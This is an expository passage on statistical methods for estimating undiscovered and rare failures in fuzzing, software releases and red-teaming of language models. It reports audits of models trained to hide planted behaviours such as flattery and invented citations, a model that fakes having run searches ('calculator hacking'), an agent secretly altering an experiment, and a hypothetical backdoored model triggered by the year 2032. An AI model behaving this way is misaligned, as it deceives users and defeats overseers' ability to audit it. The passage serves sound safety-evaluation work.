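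The 2021 finding that estimates are too low is compatible with the 2026 finding that they are too high, because the two concern different errors. Counting blocks instead of runs pushes the estimate up, and this was the main error when learning was switched off. Learning pushes the estimate down by removing singletons. An ordinary campaign has both errors, and Liyanage and colleagues note that the result can be too high or too low.

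Böhme and colleagues proposed two ways to allow for learning, and Lee and Böhme later tested both on the same eight programs with learning switched on. The first method counts only the singletons that have appeared since the fuzzer last saved an input. Its estimate was too low by a factor of about 2,600 on average. The second makes a separate estimate for each saved input and weights it by how often the fuzzer picks that input. Its estimate was too high by a factor of about 70, partly because inputs that the fuzzer has saved but not yet tried get a high default value. Counting runs instead of blocks reduced the factor to about 33. There is still no accurate estimate for a fuzzer that learns, though an engineer would much prefer the second method's overestimate.

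Adaptive bias may fade late in a campaign, when the fuzzer has little left to learn. One proposed sign of this is that the number of types seen once has fallen to match the number seen twice. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* is a plan to test this, published in February 2026 by Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues. They will check whether estimates from fuzzers with and without learning match at that point. They will also use artificial programs in which they know how much code a fuzzer can reach.

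A tester can avoid the problem by freezing the search, which means fixing the list of known types and stopping all learning. The tester then draws 10,000 fresh tests from the frozen search and counts those that show a type not on the list. Lee and Böhme obtained their true values in much the same way. If 12 of the 10,000 tests show a new type, an ordinary 95% interval for the discovery probability runs from 0.06% to 0.21%, which is far tighter than the general guarantee for Good–Turing. The drawback is that none of the 10,000 tests can build on earlier results. The estimate also applies only to the frozen search, and a search that kept learning might find more.

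### A fuzzer's risk and a user's risk

Suppose a fuzzer triggers a crash once in a thousand tests by corrupting the header of an image file. Few users will open such a file. Another crash occurs whenever someone sets their phone's language to Turkish, but the fuzzer never changes that setting. The fuzzer's discovery probability includes the first crash until the fuzzer finds it, but never includes the second.

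Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the same ratio to trial users. They count each defect a user meets during a trial release as one draw, and divide the number of defects met exactly once by the number of draws. Since the draws reflect how people use the program rather than what a fuzzer generates, the ratio estimates the chance that the next user meets a defect nobody has met before. This is closer to what a company needs to know before a release, because it accounts for how many users each defect affects. One defect on the sign-in screen can affect more users than ten in an obscure menu.

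They call the ratio a conservative upper bound. Their reasoning is that it treats every singleton as though it came from an endless supply of unseen defects, although some singletons are ordinary defects that happened to appear once. On average the ratio is therefore at least as high as the true risk. But a developer has only one set of reports, and in a single set the ratio can easily be too low. Their own simulation, with 20 equally common defects, shows how often it was high enough:

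| Encounters | Average estimate | Average true risk | Samples in which the estimate was high enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 0.59% | 89% |
| 200 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 100% |

With 25 encounters, the bound holds only slightly more often than it fails. The 89% in the third row is weak evidence for the bound, because in about 89% of samples of that size users had already met all 20 defects, so no estimate could have been too low. In the remaining samples, users had missed at least one defect, so the true risk was at least 5%. The ratio would have needed at least five singletons to reach 5%, but the average was 0.6. The bound therefore failed in nearly every sample where a defect was still unseen.

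Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas suggest adding a margin for sampling error, but for 25 encounters the general formula gives a margin of more than 100 percentage points. The ratio is a sensible estimate for a small trial, but it shouldn't serve as a limit.

The estimate also needs a record of every encounter, such as automatic crash reports. Public bug databases are unsuitable because people usually file a defect once, however many users encounter it. If every defect has one entry, every defect is a singleton and the estimate is 100%.

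Repairs complicate the estimate too. Suppose 30% of trial users hit a crash at sign-in. They report it many times, so it adds nothing to the count of singletons, but none of them reaches the rest of the program. Once the developer fixes the crash, these users can reach defects that no earlier report could have revealed. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that their bound covers defects hidden behind other defects, but they also say each estimate is valid only for the version that produced the test data. The developer would need new reports from the repaired version.

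### Splitting and merging types

The estimate depends on what counts as a type. Suppose the 10,000 tests with 12 singletons were conversations with a chatbot. If a reviewer decides that six of the singletons are variants of known failures, the estimate falls from 0.12% to 0.06%. If another reviewer splits each type by the language of the conversation and gets 200 singletons, it rises to 2%. The estimate would be 100% if every conversation were its own type, and zero if the only types were "ordinary" and "bad", with several conversations in each.

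Each of these figures estimates the chance of finding something new under its own definition, so none of them is wrong. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows the effect in data from wearable motion sensors, by measuring the share of the data that falls into categories with too few examples to be reliable. Sorting the 1,533 recordings by activity gives 14 categories, adding the tilt of the sensor gives 44, and adding the intensity of movement gives 78. The share in thinly covered categories rose each time, although the recordings were the same. Merging categories can only lower this share, so broad categories make a dataset look more complete.

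A company that doesn't freeze its list of types during a count could therefore lower its estimated risk by merging types, without finding or fixing anything. Publishing the list with the estimate lets others judge whether the types are too broad.

Sorting errors matter more here than in most statistics because the estimate depends on only a few cases. If a reviewer mistakenly gives one in every 1,000 repeats its own new label, 10,000 tests produce about ten false singletons and the estimate nearly doubles. Filing a new type under a familiar one is more dangerous because it both removes a singleton and hides a discovery, as stack hashes did with the rarest cxxfilt bugs.

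### Why red-teaming is a harder case

Automated red-teaming of language models has all these problems. Sorting failures into types depends on human judgement, a judge model classifies which outputs are failures, and most of the searches adapt to earlier results.

The samples are also much smaller than a fuzzer's. Lynch and colleagues' final workplace tests produced 760 transcripts, compared with 63.6 million tests in half a day of fuzzing. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, give an example in which a language model answers the same question 15 times. The answers have six different meanings, three of which appear only once (singletons), so the estimated chance of a new meaning is 20%. This is close to the true figure, which they set at 21%, but the estimate would have been 13% if one of the singletons had repeated the most common answer, and 27%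 if another singleton had replaced a common answer. They propose pulling the estimate towards 50% when it relies heavily on singletons. In tests on artificial data, this did about as well as Good–Turing at estimating the probability of something new.

Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, come closer to what a red team would have to do, although they study helpful prompts rather than failures. They collect short instructions that improve a model's performance and use the numbers seen once (singletons) and twice to estimate how many such instructions remain undiscovered. They decide whether two differently worded instructions are the same by comparing words, so a missed paraphrase is wrongly counted as a singleton. Each source also produces its instructions in one batch, so the draws are not fully independent. A red-teaming model that writes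 100 attacks in one batch might likewise produce few repeats, which would inflate the number of singletons, or it might stay with one theme, which would reduce it. Spangher and colleagues state that their estimate covers only what their chosen sources could still produce.

Red teams' records may not contain the necessary counts either. A MAP-Elites archive keeps one prompt per cell, so it doesn't show whether a type appeared once or 500 times. Removing duplicates before counting loses the same information. A team that wants an estimate has to log every attempt.

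The team can still get a usable estimate if it freezes the model that writes the attacks, starts a new conversation for each one, and has people check every apparent singleton. The random-sampling baseline in Rahn and colleagues' experiment nearly meets these conditions, because the models that wrote the questions did not change. The team could then report, for example, that this generator, with this judge and this list of types, finds something new in about one attempt in 800. That rate can help the team decide when to switch search methods, but it is not a limit on what users or determined attackers will find.

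### Planting known flaws

Counting singletons cannot reveal a failure that the judge never flags. If the judge had passed every transcript involving rental cars on ferries, the team would have recorded no failures of that type, and the estimate would have been the same whether such failures were rare or common. Planted flaws test the whole process, including the judge and the people who read its output. One team builds a flaw into a system, and another tries to find it without knowing what it is.

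The detection rate gives a rough estimate of what an audit missed. Suppose auditors find 7 of 10 planted flaws and also 14 real ones. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the 14 are about 70% of the total, so there are about 20 real flaws and the audit missed 6. But ten planted flaws are too few for a precise estimate. A 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 40% to 89%, so the number of missed flaws could be anywhere from 2 to 21.

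In 2025 researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four human teams to discover it. Three succeeded. In July of that year, Anthropic gave the same task to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internal workings. A single agent found the goal in 13% of attempts, and it often failed because it stuck to an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Another agent, built to hold hundreds of short conversations and look for anything worrying, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but it produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to read.

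These experiments used only a few altered models. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56, planting 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russian interests and inventing citations, in four models each. The four differed in how the team trained the model to show the behaviour and how it trained the model not to admit to it. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the behaviour, succeeding if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone. The most useful extra tool, which had another model write many openings for the target to continue as plain text, raised the rate to 58.0%.

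Some tools made the agent worse. With summaries of conversations from Petri, its success rate fell to 30.9%, because it tended to follow up Petri's leads instead of exploring for itself. But the agent found different things with and without the summaries. They raised its successes from 17 to 41 of 64 attempts on models that give in to users who are wrong, but lowered them from 60 to 37 on models that withhold information to protect animals. An audit that ran the agent separately with and without the summaries would probably miss less than one that used either approach alone.

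How the team trained a model mattered as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest versions and 22.2% on the hardest, even though both groups had the same 14 behaviours. This is a serious problem for estimating missed flaws, because nobody knows which group real flaws resemble more closely. If an audit has found 14 real flaws, the higher rate implies that it missed about 13 and the lower rate about 49.

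Real flaws could be harder to find than any of these planted flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that brief, narrow training changes a small and recognisable part of a network, whereas a flaw that emerges during ordinary training may be more spread out. Anthropic likewise warns that artificial behaviours may not be representative. The auditors also knew that each model contained something to find, which real auditors would not know. This suggests that detection rates from planted flaws are probably too optimistic, though some real flaws may be easier to find because they show up in ordinary use.

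Planted flaws may also differ in kind from flaws that nobody planted. Someone has to think of a flaw before planting it, so these tests measure how well auditors find failures that someone has already imagined. An audit could find all 14 planted behaviours and still miss every kind of failure nobody has thought of.

Old versions of real systems can partly solve this problem. A developer can keep a version with a serious, naturally occurring flaw that was discovered later, then give it to auditors who don't know about the flaw. The Go experiments came close to such a test, since one of the two adversaries that had not yet learned the cyclic attack rediscovered it. Language models are harder to test this way because an auditing model may have read about a published flaw during training, so a developer would need to use flaws it had never made public.

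## Estimating how often a found failure occurs

A developer also has to decide what to do about the failures a search found, and will want to know how often they happen in ordinary use. The search alone can't measure this because it doesn't choose inputs the way users do.

Suppose one landing in 10,000 is on a flooded runway, and the aircraft overruns in 30% of those landings but never on other runways. The true rate is then 3 overruns in 100,000 landings. A search that has learned that water raises its score might flood the runway in half of its simulations. An overrun would then occur in 15% of the simulations, which is 5,000 times the true rate.

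A tester can correct for this if both distributions are known. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ under the reference distribution, the stated distribution for which we want a frequency, and let $q(x)$ be its probability under the search. Then

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\mathbf{1}\{f(x) > \tau\} \cdot \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right].$$

Each flooded landing gets a weight of $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$, and 15% times 0.0002 is 3 in 100,000, the right answer. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, applied it to very small language models, with inputs drawn from a formally specified distribution. Importance sampling did better than the methods they tried that analyse a model's internals.

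Most red-teaming searches can't use this correction. When one language model keeps rewriting another's prompts, $q(x)$ is hard to calculate, and nobody can write down $p(x)$ for everything users might ask. The tester also has to estimate the frequency of a type of failure rather than of an exact prompt, because an exact 40-word prompt will probably never come up again.

### Nested events of rising severity

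Another solution is to have the search track probability as it runs. Engineers have long done this with a method called subset simulation. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015) introduces the method with coin flips. The chance of 20 heads in a row is about one in a million, so a direct simulation would need about a million attempts to see it once. But we can estimate the chance that the first flip is heads, then the chance that the second is heads among sequences that began with heads, and so on. Each chance is one half, which takes few attempts to measure, and their product is $1/2^{20}$.

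*Open TURNS* (2015), which describes engineering software that includes subset simulation, reports that the computation the method needs grows roughly with the logarithm of $1/P_{\text{fail}}$, while direct sampling needs computation in proportion to $1/P_{\text{fail}}$ itself. Making an event 1,000 times rarer therefore adds a few more steps to subset simulation instead of multiplying the work by 1,000.

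*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) adapts this to language models as RARETRAP. The method starts with an explicit distribution of prompts. The program draws 200 random numbers from a normal distribution and turns them into 40 tokens (words or pieces of words), using a fixed rule based on how a chosen language model, the surrogate, represents its vocabulary as numbers. The tokens need not form a sentence, so the prompts look little like what people type, but anyone with the same rule can reproduce the distribution.

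The program also needs a measure of severity. One is the length of the response, with a target of 20,000 tokens. The other is a repetition score that approaches 1 when a response keeps repeating the same phrases. Both behaviours waste a lot of computing power. The search then works as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 random prompts and measure the severity of each response.
2. Keep the most severe 10%. The mildest of these sets a threshold.
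3. Make small random changes to the numbers behind the kept prompts until there are 1,000 prompts again, all at or above the threshold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least 10% of the current prompts reach the target severity.

Step 3 differs from an ordinary search, which would move to whichever prompts score worst, however improbable they are. RARETRAP accepts or rejects each change by a rule that favours numbers the normal distribution often produces. If a change lowers the severity below the threshold, the program keeps the previous prompt and counts it again. The result approximates a random sample of all prompts above the threshold.

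Let $p_0$ be the share kept at each level, $m-1$ the number of completed levels, and $n_F$ the number of the last $N$ prompts that reach the target. The estimate is

$$\hat{p} = p_0^{\,m-1} \cdot \frac{n_F}{N}.$$

With $p_0 = 0.1$, three completed levels and 40 of 200 prompts in the last set reaching the target, the estimated failure rate is $0.1^3 \times 0.2 = 0.0002$, or 2 in 10,000. Using only the last set would give an estimate of 20%.

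In a run on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the thresholds rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118 before the search reached 20,000. The estimated failure rate was 3.35 in 10,000, based on 3,700 evaluations. The same number of random prompts would have produced about one failure on average, which is too few for a useful estimate.

### What the RARETRAP figures measure

Eshra and colleagues tested ten open-weight models plus GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and reached the target severity on all 12. They report estimates from as few as 200 evaluations, but only when the failure was common. The program tries 200 random prompts first and stops if at least 20 produce the failure, so the estimate is an ordinary count. This happened in 16 of the 40 tests on open-weight models. The rarer failures took 1,900 to 3,700 evaluations.

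The team compared four of its estimates with direct random sampling, and the averages of repeated runs agreed within the margin of error. It makes no claim about how accurate its estimates are for events much rarer than those it could check this way.

The estimated failure rate depends heavily on the choice of surrogate. Nemotron Nano 9B ran past 20,000 tokens on 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary, but on only 0.93% of prompts built from that of a small Qwen model. Each figure applies only to the kind of prompt tested, and both may be far from what users experience. With Claude, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts, which suggests how unusual they were.

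Eshra and colleagues therefore warn that their figures do not estimate how often these failures occur in deployment. The figures are more useful for comparisons on the same prompts. With the small Qwen model as surrogate, the rate of overlong responses ranged from 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. A developer could also compare one model before and after a repair.

Other methods get closer to real use, or avoid the need for a complete prompt distribution, but each depends on its own assumption:

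| Method | What the number describes | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying real conversations | The failure rate to expect in use | Future conversations and tools resemble the recorded ones |
| Forecasting from the riskiest prompts | The risk across many more prompts | The trend among the riskiest prompts continues, and later prompts come from the same source |
| Extreme value theory in fuzzing | The largest difference that more fuzzing will find | The fuzzer's behaviour has settled down, and the trend continues |
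| Propensity bounds | The least often a model shows a behaviour on given prompts | The judge correctly recognises the behaviour |

### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to estimate how often a failure occurs in use is to sample real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. They take random conversations with an older model, remove a reply and everything after it, and have the new model write that reply instead. Another model then checks the new replies for unwanted behaviour. Because the conversations are a random sample, the share of bad replies is the forecast of the rate in use.

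OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the measurements from real use. They made similar predictions retrospectively for earlier models. The paper reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, an error of that size means predicting 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

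The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live service, such as how tools behaved. Changes in what users asked mattered less. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live service, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

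It takes much less work to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. The simulation was more accurate than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but no more accurate overall. Of the 11 categories where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was more accurate in 8. Developers most need a forecast for categories like these, though nobody knows beforehand which they will be.

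Replaying conversations can also discover failures. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI found in retrospect that an automated audit of replayed conversations would have caught it before release. The method works only for fairly common failures, and OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. On a service that handles a billion messages a day, a failure at that rate would happen 5,000 times a day.

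Outside auditors don't have the private conversations. When Williams and colleagues instead used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones.

### Extrapolating to rarer failures

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. A model that refuses a dangerous request once may still comply if someone sends the same prompt 10,000 times. They call the chance that a prompt produces the behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability. Testers can measure it even when every sampled answer was harmless.

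Let $Q(n)$ be the value such that one prompt in $n$ has an elicitation probability above it. Jones and colleagues assume that, for the riskiest prompts, $-\ln Q(n)$ follows a power law in $n$. They fit this law to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extrapolate to larger $n$.

For example, suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above $e^{-8}$, or 0.03%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above $e^{-4}$, or 1.8%. Multiplying the number of prompts by ten has halved the exponent. If this continues, one prompt in 10,000 will exceed $e^{-2}$, or 14%, and one in 100,000 will exceed $e^{-1}$, or 37%. We could then use a test of 1,000 prompts in which the model almost always refused to predict that someone sending 100,000 will find a prompt that works more than a third of the time.

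When the team used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological instructions were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. The forecasts are precise enough to warn a developer but not to support a promise about safety. The small and large sets came from the same source, and the team did not test what happens when users change their behaviour or attackers adapt to the model.

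*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* instead tests interpolated versions of a model at settings where failure is common, then extrapolates the trend to settings where failure is rare. The trend is empirical and may not hold elsewhere.

Baez, Frias and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory*, extrapolate the size of a failure instead of its frequency. Their fuzzer looks for pairs of secrets, such as two passwords, that make a program do different amounts of work. An attacker who can time the program might then learn something about the secret. The team fits a curve to all the differences above a high threshold. The chance that such a difference exceeds the threshold by more than $t$ is

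$$\left(1 + \frac{\xi t}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ the shape. If $\xi$ is negative, the differences have an upper limit. At zero the curve becomes an exponential, $e^{-t/\sigma}$. If $\xi$ is positive, very large differences are too likely for a reliable forecast, and the program falls back on the largest one seen so far.

On a password check from a Java library, the largest difference in the first 3,226 tests was 69 instructions. With an exponential curve, each doubling of the number of further tests added about 7 to the predicted maximum. The forecast for the next 20,000 tests was 73, with a 95% interval from 48 to 99, and the fuzzer found 96. For the next 1,000 tests, the interval ended at 50, well below the 84 the fuzzer found. On larger libraries, the forecasts were 33% to 207% too high. These errors are unsurprising because a fuzzer that learns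 may never settle into the fixed pattern the theory assumes. Even an accurate forecast would not show how often an attacker will succeed, because it predicts only what the fuzzer will find.

### Lower bounds on propensity

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, trains investigator models to write realistic prompts that bring out a behaviour described in words. Training is difficult when the behaviour is very rare, because an investigator that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann explains that the lab uses a separate proposal model to provide a smoother reward, a lower bound called the propensity bound (PRBO).

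A standard inequality shows how such a bound can work. Suppose the proposal model $q$ writes only responses that show the behaviour, and let $p_m(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the target model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. Then

$$\ln P(\text{behaviour} \mid x) \geq \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[\ln p_m(y \mid x) - \ln q(y)\big].$$

If $q$ always writes the same harmful sentence, and the target would write that sentence once in a million replies, the bound is one in a million. If $q$ instead chooses evenly among 1,000 harmful sentences that each have this probability, the bound rises to one in 1,000. The target may also produce the behaviour in ways that $q$ never does, so the true rate can be much higher than the bound.

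According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, Transluce's investigators found previously unknown behaviours in Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models, including encouragement of self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. A lower bound on the share of harmful replies to one such prompt does not bound the share of harmful replies in actual use. Schwettmann says that these methods don't show how likely the situations are in the real world, and that testers need user data or realistic simulated users to estimate that.

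The examples a search returns may not be typical of the failure either. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests whether a program can sample a model's failures in proportion to how likely the model is to produce them. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline that collects real examples by random sampling and then trains a copy of the model on them.

### What a small sample allows

Many tests avoid these methods and simply run one scenario several times. The result needs an interval, because a small sample fits a wide range of true rates. If a failure never occurs in $n$ independent runs, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval, a common choice for small samples, is

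$$\frac{3.84}{n + 3.84}.$$

For 20 runs this is 16%. A model that fails 16% of the time would still get through 20 runs without a failure about 3% of the time. Other results give these intervals:

| Failures | Runs | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0% to 16% |
| 1 | 20 | 1% to 24% |
| 11 | 20 | 34% to 74% |
| 0 | 300 | 0% to 1.3% |
| 30 | 300 | 7% to 14% |

The ranges in the first two rows overlap almost completely, so these results don't show that a model with no failures in 20 runs is safer than a model with one. The third row matches the simulated workplace in which Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly changed an experiment in 11 of 20 runs. The behaviour is clearly common in that scenario, but to estimate how often it would happen in use, we would also need to know how often AI agents face similar situations. We can't learn that from more runs of the same scenario.

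The interval also assumes random draws. If the search that floods runways produces 150 overruns in 1,000 simulations, the formula gives an interval of 13% to 17%. That is a precise estimate of the search's overrun rate, but it provides almost no information about how often aircraft overrun runways in actual operation.

### When frequency should not decide

A team with 200 confirmed failures and time to fix 20 can reasonably start by ranking them by frequency. Jones and colleagues point out that optimising for a behaviour can turn up examples too rare to occur in practice. But a failure with a low estimated frequency may still be worth fixing.

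Engineers should work out the cause of a failure before relying on an estimate of how often it occurs, because until then they don't know which events to count. The first example they find may be an unusual member of a common type. If General Motors had estimated only how often a driver's knee knocks the key fob of a Cobalt, the figure would have left out the stalls caused by heavy key rings.

An attacker can also make a rare input common. Apparently no one exploited KataGo's cyclic weakness in years of normal play, but once Kellin Pelrine had learned the attack, he used it to win most of his games. Similarly, a company can take little comfort from a rate of 2 in 10,000 random prompts for RARETRAP's overlong responses if someone who finds one such prompt can send it a million times. For failures like these, it is more useful to estimate how much effort an attacker needs to find a working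 input and whether they can repeat the attack.

A change in circumstances can have the same effect without an attacker. Hilton's *Low probability estimation* gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No sample of real conversations from before then, however large, would contain the failure, but it could be routine afterwards.
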